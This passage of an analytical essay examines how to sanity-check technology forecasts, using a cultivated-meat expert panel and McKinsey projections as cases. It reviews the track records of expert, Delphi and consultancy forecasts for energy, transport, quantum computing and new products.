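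Steps often depend on the same underlying cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that cheap production turns out to be technically easy, in which case each step has a 95% chance. If it turns out to be hard, each has a 45% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now about 40%:

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.40

McKinsey's factors are probably linked in this way, because a low price would attract buyers, and buyers would attract investors. But success on one factor can also hurt another. A cheap product threatens farmers more than an expensive one, so a low price may make bans more likely.

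Multiplying is also wrong when two items on the list are alternatives. For example, cells could feed on cheap purified amino acids or a hydrolysate made from soya. If each route has an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%, but treating both as requirements gives 16%. A condition such as "people buy the product" can also be partly true, and a product that only some people like might still reach the low case.

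### The same checks on the panel

An elicitation has fewer dollar figures to divide, but a reader can divide its probabilities instead. Any year in which the industry sells more than a million tonnes also counts as one in which it sells more than 100,000, so dividing the panel's probability for a million tonnes by its probability for 100,000 gives the panel's implied chance of the industry reaching a million if it reaches 100,000.

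| Deadline | Chance of passing 100,000 tonnes | If so, chance of passing 1 million | If so, chance of passing 10 million | If so, chance of passing 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2031 | 15% | 20% | Not asked | Not asked |
| End of 2036 | 22% | 41% | 33% | Not asked |
| End of 2051 | 46% | 67% | 58% | 50% |

The panel's greatest doubt about 2051 was whether the industry would pass the first threshold, 100,000 tonnes. If it does, the panel's figures give two-to-one odds that it will also pass a million. These odds are ratios of pooled figures, so they may not match what any single member believed.

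The reasoning of one panel member, Forecaster 3, provides a cross-check. Forecaster 3 thought that if the industry sold 100,000 tonnes in 2031, it had perhaps a 50% chance of growing by 60% a year, which would take it to a million tonnes in 2036. Half of the panel's 15% probability of 100,000 tonnes in 2031 is 7.5%, close to the 9% the panel gave for a million tonnes by 2036. An industry that passes 100,000 tonnes later but grows faster could account for the small difference.

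The implied growth rates make the panel look less gloomy than its critics suggest. Starting from 10 tonnes in 2021, which Dullaghan thought was too high, reaching 100,000 tonnes in 2031 would take growth of about 150% a year, almost Tesla's record. Reaching it in 2051 would take 36% a year for thirty years, or 47% if the industry started from one tonne. Solar energy grew 42.5% a year over three decades, between those last two rates. The panel gave the 2051 outcome a 46% chance, so it put nearly even odds on cultivated meat growing about as fast as solar, one of the great successes in energy.

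The definitions are harder to check. Rethink Priorities meant its 51% minimum for cultured cells to be by weight, but the instructions to the panel left this out, and the members' comments don't make clear whether they were thinking of weight or volume. Future Meat was aiming for a chicken product with 45% cultivated meat and a lamb product with 60%, so only the lamb would meet the minimum. The wording also doesn't specify whether a tonne of the lamb counts as a tonne or as the 600 kilograms of cells in it.

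Participants at The Unjournal's 2026 workshop found the same gap in published cost estimates, which give the cost of a kilogram of cells but don't specify what share of the final product is cells. Cells that cost $50 a kilogram would add $5 to the cost of a kilogram of burger if they made up a tenth of it. One participant cited a dumpling study that used 1.2% cell extract, which at that price would add 60 cents per kilogram.

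Rethink Priorities put the condition about transformative AI in one sentence of its methods section and did not define the term there. To see how much the condition could matter, suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance of such AI by 2051, and that it would raise the chance of passing 100,000 tonnes to 70% and the chance of passing 50 million to 40%. The panel's 46% for the lower threshold would then become 53%, and its 9% for the higher one would become 18%. The condition therefore matters most for the largest outcomes, which are the ones that interested the funders. Later summaries can easily keep such conditions. The European Science-Media Hub's *Projections to 2050* mentions both the AI assumption and the rule on cell content in a short note.

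In the background reading, Manheim reported a thousandfold unit error in a table's price for the growth factor FGF2, but on CE Delft's figures the table was right. It gave CE Delft's price as $1.3–2.3 billion a kilogram, and he objected that the original figure was per gram. CE Delft's starting price was $1.3–2.3 million a gram, which is the same price. Labelling a price per gram as a price per kilogram would also have made FGF2 look a thousand times cheaper, not dearer. The problem was probably that the table compared CE Delft's price at the time with Humbird's price for a large future industry, which was thousands of times lower.

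The mistake in the amino acid question made it impossible to score fairly. Rethink Priorities had asked whether these ingredients would add less than $20 to the cost of a kilogram of meat by 2031. Three members answered 10%, 14% and 40%, and Rethink Priorities withheld the pooled result. If amino acids fall below $5, as the Good Food Institute's *How to make amino acids more affordable for cultivated meat* suggests they could, the answer could be yes for amino acids alone but no if the more expensive proteins are included.

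Such mistakes may have had little effect on the tonnage forecasts, since Rethink Priorities found no statistically significant link between members' forecasts of cheap ingredients and their forecasts of volume. But with only eight forecasters, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so this is weak evidence.

The pooled figures also hide disagreement about the size of the whole market. Forecaster 1's range for world production of conventional meat and seafood in 2051 was 30 million to 600 million tonnes, and Forecaster 3's was 695 million to 1.1 billion, so the two don't overlap. Fifty million tonnes of cultivated meat would exceed all conventional production at the bottom of Forecaster 1's range, but would be less than 5% of it at the top of Forecaster 3's. Two forecasters could give the same probability for 50 million tonnes while assuming quite different levels of conventional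 production.

### A checklist, and what it misses

For either kind of forecast, a reader can work through these questions with a calculator:

1. What does the number count, in which unit and year, and how much of the new technology must a product contain?
2. Which conditions appear only in the methods section or a footnote?
3. What price do sales and volume imply, and does it cover the production cost?
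4. Do the text, the charts and the summary give the same figures?
5. How fast must sales grow from their latest actual level, and has anything of similar size grown that fast?
6. How many factories would that take, at what cost, and when must construction start?
7. Which steps must all succeed, and how likely is each one if the earlier ones have happened?
8. If the forecast gives probabilities for several thresholds, what do their ratios imply?
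9. How far apart were the highest and lowest individual answers?

These checks can't detect a forecast that is consistent but wrong. A forecast that multiplies an invented price of $12 by an invented tonnage would pass the third question. The checks work poorly on a market report that gives only dollars and a growth rate, because there is no volume to divide by. They also miss any obstacle that neither the forecaster nor the reader has thought of, and can't show how the experts who declined to take part would have answered.

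Some inputs aren't public. Elliot Swartz of the Good Food Institute told the 2026 workshop that there are basically no published studies of how much feed becomes meat, and very little information on what the equipment costs. Checking a cost estimate's arithmetic doesn't help if nobody outside the companies can check its inputs.

The checks can also reject a forecast that turns out to be right. A 2011 forecast that Tesla's sales would grow by 158% a year for a decade would have failed the growth check, since almost nothing had grown that fast for that long.

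## How expert forecasts of technology have turned out

A forecast can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct, so it helps to know how often earlier experts were right. Researchers have compared several sets of old technology forecasts with what happened. Energy specialists expected costs to fall more slowly than they did. About three quarters of the advances that Japanese transport specialists predicted did not happen.

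### Energy costs in 2019

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past expert forecasts with forecasts from simple cost models that also started from past years, and checked both against the costs observed in 2019. They had enough data to do this for six technologies, which *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, lists as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which splits water to make hydrogen. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

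The models contain no engineering. They extend a past trend in one of two ways:

Wright's law: cost = A × Q^(−b), where Q is everything produced so far

Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−mt), where t is time

Under Wright's law, the cost falls by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), each time cumulative production Q doubles. If b is 0.32, the cut is 20%, so a panel that cost $100 when the industry had made a million of them costs $80 after two million and $64 after four million. Under the second formula, Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore's prediction about microchips, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however many units people buy.

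Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost nine times in ten. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

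A wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the actual outcome, and Meng and colleagues found that experts generally give narrower ranges than models do. Model ranges can be very wide. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* fits a Moore's law trend to solar costs from 1977 to 2009. It forecasts 6 cents a kilowatt-hour for home solar power in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. A range that wide is likely to contain the actual cost but is of little use to a planner. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual outcomes, which the width of their ranges can't explain, so the experts did do worse.

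Experts and models mostly erred in the same direction, with central forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because new policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector. A trend fitted to earlier years will miss a change like that. The experts could in principle have foreseen it, but they had a social reason for caution. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that anyone who predicts an 80% fall in ten years risks "getting laughed out of the room", even though solar costs have fallen that much.

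Meng and colleagues don't conclude that models beat experts in general. Six technologies over one decade is a small sample, and the results aren't independent, because some of the same policies helped both wind and solar. For onshore wind, extending the long-run cost trend would have been about as wrong as the experts' forecasts, because auctions and larger turbines cut costs much faster than that trend after 2014.

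Battery costs have also fallen much faster than experts forecast. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which together suggest that battery packs will cost about $100 a kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices had reached that level by 2024. The market price may include car batteries, which may cost less than truck batteries, but that could hardly explain a gap of 26 years.

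The same paper recommends Wright's law instead. Battery costs have fallen 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production has grown by 60% a year, from which the paper projects $27 in 2050. But if both trends continued, production would double nearly 18 times between 2024 and 2050, and the price would fall from $100 to about 30 cents, less than the raw materials cost. Reaching $27 takes only four doublings, or about six years of growth at 60% a year. The projection must therefore assume that growth slows sharply, and predicting when it will slow requires a forecast of adoption.

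*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many published projections for solar power remained too pessimistic. Solar prices have fallen with some interruptions, such as a small rise in early 2021, when polysilicon, a raw material for panels, became much more expensive.

Cost forecasts may be more accurate when experts judge a technology's traits instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts only how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation customers needed. The researchers then projected costs from the rates at which costs had fallen for past technologies with similar traits. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. That is promising, but the actual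 costs were already available to the researchers, so the method still has to be tested on a technology whose costs are unknown.

### Japan's transport surveys

It takes more judgement to assess a forecast that a technology will exist by a certain year than to compare a price forecast with the actual price. Japan has an unusually long record of forecasts of the first kind. *How Should We Design Foresight* (Urashima, 2025) lists six national surveys between 1971 and 1997 and a seventh in 2001. They use the Delphi method, which the foresight researcher Cuhls explains began largely as a way to estimate when a technology would arrive.

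In *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation*, Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues (2026) found that about 25% of transport forecasts had come true, based on 647 observations on 167 topics, from high-speed rail to self-driving vehicles. Forecasts about aviation and rail were the least accurate. Tatiana Kulakova, one of the researchers, blames environmental constraints, slow institutions and the long life of transport infrastructure, which makes countries slow to replace it.

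If the surveyed experts gave dates that they thought each advance was equally likely to arrive before or after, about half of the advances should have arrived on time. Only a quarter did, which suggests that the experts were too optimistic. Some of the rest may have arrived only a few years late, which would make the record less poor. There are also about four observations for each topic, so one advance that never arrived could count as several failures.

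The second round of a Delphi survey is supposed to improve on the first, but here 23.4% of second-round forecasts came true, compared with 26.4% of first-round ones. If each round supplied half of the observations, the difference is about ten forecasts out of more than 600, which could easily be due to chance. The second round doesn't seem to have helped, but the figures are weak evidence that it made the forecasts worse.

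Olesia Maibakh, another of the researchers, suggests that feedback pushes people to conform and suppresses unusual views that might be right. But conformity should bring the answers closer together, and the same study found that a second round can spread them further apart. Her proposed remedy, which doesn't depend on that explanation, is to replace the second round with meetings about why the experts disagree, much as Manheim wanted for the cultivated meat panel.

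In *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025) examined five national surveys from Japan, Germany, Britain and Russia. Experts' ratings of each topic's importance shifted systematically between rounds, and in most cases the spread of their answers grew. Some scholars argue that long-range forecasts are valuable mainly for the consensus experts reach while making them, rather than for their accuracy, but on this evidence experts often don't reach one.

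The result doesn't show that second-round answers are less accurate, because ratings of a topic's importance can't be checked against later events. Part of the change may also come from experts dropping out. In the Korean survey that Dannemand Andersen and colleagues described, about a quarter did not return for the second round.

Niyazov and colleagues also found that accuracy did not rise steadily as a technology matured. Experts did worst on technologies in the middle stages, which were just coming into practical use or going through their first improvements. They did much better on early research and on products that were already spreading. One explanation is that the middle stages, where cultivated meat is now, are when technologies fail for commercial reasons and several solutions to the same problem compete. Forecasters found it hard, for example, to tell that battery cars would beat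 hydrogen cars.

### Earlier retrospectives

The most generous assessment is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 1990s forecasts of what armies would have in 2020 from a magazine-style article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, the findings of an Army project and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, such as that robotic ground vehicles would serve as scouts, and left out any too vague to score. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true").

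A statement earned full marks if a fully tested system existed in any technologically developed country, or if someone was selling it or using it, even experimentally. The system did not have to be widely used. By this standard, a forecast that cultivated meat would be available by 2020 came true that December, when one restaurant in Singapore served it.

The scale also allowed partial credit. For the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, most raters gave half marks and one gave zero. When raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing score and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

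They also simplified the wording, which turned conditional estimates into unconditional forecasts. If a forecaster had written that a weapon was possible provided research went well, they recorded that the weapon would exist by 2020. The forecaster then gets full credit if the weapon exists, though he only called it possible, and loses marks if it doesn't, even if the research he was counting on went badly.

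Kott and Perconti judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, but found that accuracy differed greatly between information technologies and technologies with physical effects. Some of the forecasters were insiders, which gave them an advantage over an outside panel. Big American weapons programmes often take two decades from concept to first use, so an insider writing in the 1990s could have seen some of the plans for 2020. Kott and Perconti suspect that the novelist's Army post helped him.

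*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a much stricter standard. It counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 was correct if the event came between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, compared with 14% of longer ones, even though the rule gives longer forecasts a wider margin in years.

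Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two made a statistically significant difference, the method and the time horizon. Quantitative methods predicted dates most accurately, but the events that experts had forecast were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Another possibility is that experts choose safer things to forecast. Forecasts of how long an event would take were as likely to be too long as too short, which differs from the pessimism of the energy experts and the optimism of the transport experts.

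In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that reviewers judged fewer than half of them good and timely. The forecasts were clearly poorly calibrated, since "very likely" predictions should be right more than half the time. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why from their data.

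Kott and Perconti cite two further studies. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked forecasts from 1981 about whether 18 developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years, and 13 (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin for each would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty. Halal's forecasts gave the year in which a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. At a horizon of ten years, the errors averaged three years in one direction and one in the other. Halal's forecasts are the closest of those reviewed here to forecasts of adoption, and errors of that size would mostly pass Fye's rule. However, the assessors apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%, which leaves more room for lenient judgement than sales records would.

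*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an essay from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, finds serious limitations in all these studies except Halal's, which is not among its examples. The blog version, *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, explains that such work is difficult because old forecasts are often too vague to score, the facts needed to check them can be hard to find, and forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence.

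### Why the results disagree

The same forecast can be marked right or wrong depending on the marking rule. Suppose that in 2000 a panel forecasts that delivery robots will come into use in 2010. A company has a fully tested robot in 2009 but sells none until 2014. Kott and Perconti would give the panel full marks because the robot existed in time. Fye and colleagues would mark the forecast wrong because their window for actual use ended in 2013. If the panel had instead given a range of 2006 to 2018, a researcher who marks ranges would count the forecast as right.

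| Study | What the forecasters predicted | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Good and timely, in reviewers' judgement | Under 50% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Whether 18 developments would happen in 30 years | The yes or no was correct | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | The year of an event | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
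| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | The technology existed anywhere, with partial credit | "Quite high" |
| Niyazov and colleagues | Advances in transport | The forecast came true | 25% |
| Meng and colleagues | Cost in 2019 | Actual cost within the 5th–95th percentile range | Models right much more often than experts |

The choice of technologies can probably explain why energy experts were too pessimistic and transport experts too optimistic, but the marking rules can't. Meng and colleagues needed a cost for 2019, so they could only include technologies that somebody was still making. An energy technology that engineers had abandoned in 2012 would have had no 2019 cost to compare with the forecast, however optimistic its experts had been. The Japanese surveys covered advances that might never happen, and the failures stayed in the sample. Someone who studied only the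 transport advances that succeeded might well find that their costs also fell faster than experts expected.

A product can also get cheap faster than experts expect and still spread slowly. Quartz reported that politics and opposition from established energy companies had held back renewable power even as its costs fell below the forecasts. Gambhir and colleagues (2021) complain that people who project costs make surprisingly little use of research on how innovations develop, although both fields study the same technologies.

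### What carries over to forecasts of adoption

Experts' ranges for adoption are probably too narrow as well, since energy experts were overconfident even about costs, which are easier to define than demand. Suppose a panel's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time and the misses fall equally on both sides. Outcomes above the top of the range would then happen 15% of the time, though the panel gives them a 5% chance. The cultivated meat panel's 3% chance of a million tonnes by the end of 2031 could therefore easily have been too low when its members gave it.

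The direction of the energy experts' error is a poorer guide. Optimists about cultivated meat are right that experts have been too pessimistic before, but those forecasts were about technologies that had already survived. So far the cultivated meat industry has sold less than even the panel's low forecasts seemed to allow for. Experts' better record on computers and communication gives some reason to trust forecasts about software more than forecasts about meat. But that record comes from predictions that technologies would exist, and a program that exists may still have few users.

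Fye and colleagues found that experts judge whether something will happen better than when, which is a problem for panels that forecast by deadline. For each of the cultivated meat panel's questions about volume, a forecaster had to judge both whether the industry would reach a given size and whether it would do so by 2031, 2036 or 2051. Questions without deadlines might have suited experts better, but a "no" could never be confirmed. The panel's last deadline was also thirty years after the forecasts, and Fye and colleagues excluded anything over twenty years as an outlier.

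None of the scored studies shows whether experts' probabilities of adoption are well calibrated. A hit rate of 25% would be well calibrated if the experts had given each event a 25% chance, but Japan's surveys produced expected dates rather than probabilities. Cost elicitations contain probabilities, but about prices. Van Sluisveld, Harmsen and colleagues noted in *Comparing future patterns of energy system change in 2°C scenarios* that elicitations had rarely covered how widely people would use a technology, and ran one that did. Between 2014 and 2016 they asked 39 experts, 6 to 12 per technology, for low, central and high figures for the spread of solar, wind, nuclear, biomass and carbon capture by 2030 and 2050.

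The experts were cautious about some technologies but not all. For a world that limits warming to 2°C, they expected solar power to grow faster than the computer models behind climate scenarios did, and they expected less reliance on nuclear power and carbon capture. They gave one set of forecasts for a world without a global climate agreement and another for a world with deep cuts in emissions. If the world ends up between the two, it will be hard to decide in 2030 which set to compare with the results.

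Modellers' projections are not a reliable substitute for expert forecasts. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* reports that projections for products people buy in small units, such as heat pumps and electric cars, often miss the actual outcome, even when they are meant to be realistic.

The main adoption forecasts in this field have not yet come due. The AI panel's question on work hours will be resolved using 2030 data, and the earliest deadline for the cultivated meat tonnage forecasts is the end of 2031.

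Even many forecasts with known outcomes may not be enough to test very low probabilities. Suppose twenty panels each give a different technology a 3% chance of reaching some large volume. If 3% is right, there is a 54% chance that none of the twenty reaches it. If the true chance is 10%, there is a 12% chance that none does. Twenty failures would therefore favour 3% without ruling out 10%. The evidence would be weaker still if a recession or a fall in investment could cause several of the technologies to fail at once.

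## How consultancy and market-research projections have turned out

Nobody seems to have compared a large set of consultancy projections with what happened, as Meng and colleagues did for experts' forecasts of energy costs. Most of the evidence comes from checks of two related kinds of forecast: published predictions of booming markets, and companies' sales forecasts for their own new products. Both were usually too high.

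### Predictions of booming markets

In a 1986 *California Management Review* article, Steven Schnaars and Conrad Berenson reviewed a sample of technology forecasts from the previous twenty years. Fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*, a post by Duncan Chapple, who specialises in companies' dealings with industry analysts. Schnaars and Berenson thought that many forecasters had been too impressed by the technology or the mood of the time and had neglected basic facts about the market. Chapple does not say how many forecasts they reviewed or what rule they used to decide which had come true. The figure is only a rough guide, because the scores of expert forecasts depended heavily on such rules.

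Schnaars returned to the subject in his book *Megamistakes* (1989). According to *Flawed Forecasts*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, he surveyed dozens of sources, including business magazines, company studies and Herman Kahn's 1967 book about the year 2000. The hundred innovations that Albright's reviewers assessed also came from Kahn's book, so Schnaars and Albright partly covered the same forecasts.

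Many of the forecasters weren't consultants either. *Back to the future again*, another review of the book, mentions a director of America's National Institute of Dental Research who expected tooth decay and gum disease to almost disappear in the 1970s. So the book's failed forecasts can't show that consultancies do worse than experts.

In 1969 the Institute for the Future predicted in a study for the telephone company AT&T that Americans would have 3 million picture telephones in use by 1985, bringing in $5 billion of revenue. According to *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a collection of passages from the book, the device had awed visitors to the 1964 World's Fair, but few customers would pay for it. By the early 1980s AT&T was offering special rooms for video meetings, which mostly failed too.

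Dividing the revenue by the number of phones gives about $1,670 a year each, or $140 a month, which alone should have raised doubts. But Schnaars thought the picture telephone would have struggled even at a lower price, because people rarely need to see the person they are calling and prefer to meet when it matters. Comparing the price with the production cost would not have revealed this weak demand.

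In 1968, when businesses had about 4,000 fax machines for sending correspondence, one executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. The machines were expensive and slow, and sales reached nearly 300,000 only in 1987, after prices had fallen and performance had improved.

*Megamistakes* looks harsher now than it did in 1989, because several of the technologies it listed as failures have since succeeded. *What lessons from Megamistakes continue to apply* argues that many of the forecasts were right about the idea and wrong only about the timing. People do now make video calls and use their phones as computers. How much credit the forecasters deserve depends on who used their forecasts. The forecast of video calls would have helped someone imagining life in the next century, but a company that invested in 1969 would have had to wait decades. AT&T would not have earned its $5 billion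 even then, because video calls eventually ran on general-purpose phones and computers.

Schnaars found one large exception, the computer industry, where even very optimistic forecasts tended to come true. He attributed this to the steady direction of change. Computers got cheaper and better every year, and each improvement brought in more customers, while other industries changed more slowly and erratically. The essay adds that many kinds of company stood to gain from better computing, whereas hardly anyone outside AT&T cared whether picture telephones succeeded.

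Generative AI also has many uses and many companies working to improve it, so it resembles the exception more than cultivated meat does. But individual computing products have disappointed. In 1984 analysts expected "computerphones", which combined a telephone with a personal computer, to become a market of $1 billion a year within a few years. Buyers found that a computer with a modem did the job just as well.

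Short-term forecasts for established industries are much more accurate. *Business Week* magazine has published yearly outlooks for American industries since 1978. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that 80% of them correctly predicted the direction in which an industry would move in the coming year. In all five industries examined, the specific forecasts were also more accurate on average than a naive forecast. Some of those correct predictions were probably easy, because an industry that is growing one year usually grows the next, and forecasters of a new technology have no such record to use.

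### What companies expect to sell

Companies know more about their own products than a consultancy does, and they find out within a year or so how wrong their forecasts were. In a 2002 survey by Kenneth Kahn, managers reported that their new-product forecasts were 58% accurate on average one year after launch. *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, breaks down accuracy by type of product.

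| Type of new product | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cheaper version of an existing product | 72% |
| Improved version | 65% |
| New variety in an existing line | 63% |
| Existing product sold in a new market | 54% |
| Product new to the company | 47% |
| Product new to the world | 40% |

"Accuracy" here presumably means 100% minus the percentage error, which can be measured against either the forecast or actual sales. If a company forecast sales of 100,000 and the forecast was 40% accurate, it could have sold 40,000 by the first measure or 62,500 by the second. By the first measure, McKinsey's medium case for cultivated meat in 2025 was at most 2% accurate.

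That comparison is unfair to McKinsey, because Kahn's survey covered a narrower kind of forecast. The products were ready to sell, and each company controlled its own price, advertising and launch date. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) reports that the forecasts in the survey typically covered no more than 36 months. The survey also left out products that had failed in the laboratory. The managers reported their own accuracy, and they may have remembered their better forecasts more easily. Even so, their forecasts for products new to the world were wrong by more than half, on average.

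The survey does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, but older evidence does. *Forecasting Methods for Marketing* (Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre, 1987) cites a 1967 survey of new products by Donald Tull. The median forecast was wrong by 26%, and the median bias was about 22% toward optimism, so most of the error was overestimation.

Such a bias can arise even if nobody is optimistic. Suppose a company is considering ten products, each of which would sell 100,000 units. Its forecasts are noisy but unbiased, with five at 150,000 and five at 50,000. If the company launches the five that look best, its forecasts for those five are all 50% too high, although its ten forecasts were right on average. *From Noise to Bias* (2021) found this effect in experiments where people chose, forecast and produced a new product. Kahn, in *Identifying the Biases in New Product Forecasting*,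 gives another explanation, that product managers tend to raise their forecasts to get a product approved.

Both explanations could apply to consultancies. A firm that makes rough estimates for twenty technologies and writes reports about the five with the largest estimated markets will publish figures that are too high, even if its analysts are careful and have no stake in the result. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need the forecasts for products that were never launched, or the estimates for technologies that the firm chose not to write about.

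Formal models don't reliably produce better forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues describe a test by Rao, who used six models of how products spread to forecast sales of dishwashers, air conditioners, clothes driers and colour televisions up to three years ahead. These models had average errors of 43% to 81%, compared with 18.5% for a straight-line projection. They depend on an estimate of where sales will level off, and early sales give little indication of that. However, all the forecasts started from a single year, so another starting point might have given a different ranking.

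Companies that sell forecasting models have checked them against real launches more than 1,500 times and reported impressive results. Armstrong and colleagues doubted these checks because the sellers had run them, and noted that several earlier reviewers had complained of a lack of systematic and unbiased tests.

An independent test came later. Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, forecast how many people would try a new product in its first year. Their method has two steps:

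1. From earlier launches, find the average share of first-year buyers who had already bought the product by week 13.
2. Divide the number of people who have tried the new product by week 13 by that share.

In an invented example, if 6% of households have tried a new product, and earlier products had reached 40% of their first-year buyers by the same point after launch, the forecast is that 6% / 0.4, or 15%, of households will try it in its first year. On twelve national launches, the method's average error was 13%, compared with 27–30% for three established models. On 34 further launches, all of new drugs, it had 43% less error than the most accurate model.

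A few months of sales can therefore be very informative if the forecaster has records of similar products and is forecasting only the rest of the year. Cultivated meat has neither the sales nor the similar products, and market-research firms usually lack both when they project a new market ten years ahead.

### Projections that their authors revised

BCG (2024) revised the forecast of the quantum computing market that the firm had published in 2021. It kept its long-term figures of $450–850 billion in economic value by 2040 and a market of $90–170 billion for the companies selling hardware and software. It cut its estimate of what users would gain before 2030, calling its earlier assumptions "overly optimistic". It now expects users to gain $100–500 million a year from the error-prone machines available this decade, mostly through simulations of materials and chemicals.

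BCG attributed the cut to harder engineering than expected and stronger competition from ordinary computers. That competition had grown partly because AI had become good at scientific problems that BCG had expected quantum computers to solve.

The first reason may only delay the benefits, but the second also casts doubt on the long-term figures. Ivezic raised the same objection to McKinsey's figures. BCG could still be right if later machines can solve problems that no ordinary computer could approach. But it expects full-scale error correction only after 2040, so much of the value would have to come from machines without full-scale correction.

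The revision also made the 2040 figure harder to reach, because it left the date unchanged. If both of BCG's estimates are yearly amounts, the value to users must rise from at most $500 million around 2030 to at least $450 billion in 2040. That is a 900-fold increase in ten years, or almost a doubling every year. Such growth isn't impossible, since value can jump when a machine becomes good enough for a whole class of problems.

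BCG's forecast of sales has held up much better than its forecast of value. It still expects sellers to earn $1–2 billion by 2030. Matt Langione, who co-wrote the revised forecast, called the early optimism about revenue "well founded" and said that revenues were already approaching $1 billion a year in 2024. But governments were placing more than half of the orders, and large companies were paying for trials. Sellers were taking in roughly two to ten times what BCG expects users to gain each year. For 2040, BCG expects users to gain five times as much as sellers earn.

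High sales in 2024 therefore show that governments and companies wanted to find out what quantum computers could do, but they are weak evidence that the machines will be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to users. Someone scoring the 2021 forecast could call it a success or a failure depending on whether they measured sales or value to users.

McKinsey's lowest estimate of the value to users in 2035 is $1.3 trillion, well above BCG's highest estimate for 2040. The two firms may count benefits differently, but if they are measuring roughly the same thing, at least one of the estimates will prove far wrong.

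Revisions can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it was. Influencer Relations reproduces a chart of forecasts by the market-research firm IDC for Intel's Itanium processor. IDC lowered its forecasts repeatedly over four years, and they became more accurate. Suppose a firm forecasts sales of $10 billion four years ahead, then $6 billion, $3 billion and finally $1.2 billion, and actual sales are $1 billion. The last forecast was only 20% too high, but a company that built a factory because of the first one would have expected ten times the actual sales. A fair comparison has to account for how far ahead the firm made each forecast.

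### The forecasts people remember

In the best-known story about a consultancy's forecast, McKinsey is said to have told AT&T in the early 1980s to expect about 900,000 mobile-phone subscribers in the United States by 2000. By then there were more than 100 million, over a hundred times the forecast. Supporters of new technologies like this story because it suggests that cautious analysts fail to foresee major changes.

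The story of McKinsey's 900,000 forecast for mobile phones is poorly documented. Its details vary, and some versions give 900,000 as the worldwide figure. It usually circulates without McKinsey's study, so nobody can tell what McKinsey was asked. The number might have been a conditional estimate of how many people would buy phones if they stayed as heavy and expensive as they were then, which they didn't. McKinsey might also have given a range, from which people repeated 900,000 because it sounded the most absurd. The story is plausible, but it shouldn't count as a scored forecast.

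Even if every detail is right, one case shows little about whether forecasts are usually too high or too low. AT&T also received the study that predicted 3 million picture telephones, which was too high. Few people tell that story because most have never thought about the picture telephone, while mobile phones became part of everyday life, which makes a forecast that underestimated them easy to remember.

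Schnaars and Carvalho, in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, read what people published between the mid-1940s and 1964 about the prospects for computers. They concluded that experts had failed to foresee the machines' effects only before 1950, when very few computers existed. Many people believe, mistakenly, that hardly anyone foresaw how important computers would be.

Published forecasts are a biased sample, however. Magazines print exciting forecasts more readily than dull ones, and a consultancy that advises a client to stay out of a market has little reason to publish that advice. If the mobile-phone story is true, the forecast was private, and there may be many other cautious ones that outsiders have never seen. The poor results in *Megamistakes* could therefore overstate how optimistic forecasters are with paying clients. They would still be a fair guide to published forecasts,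 which are the ones readers compare with expert panels.

### What a fair scoring would need

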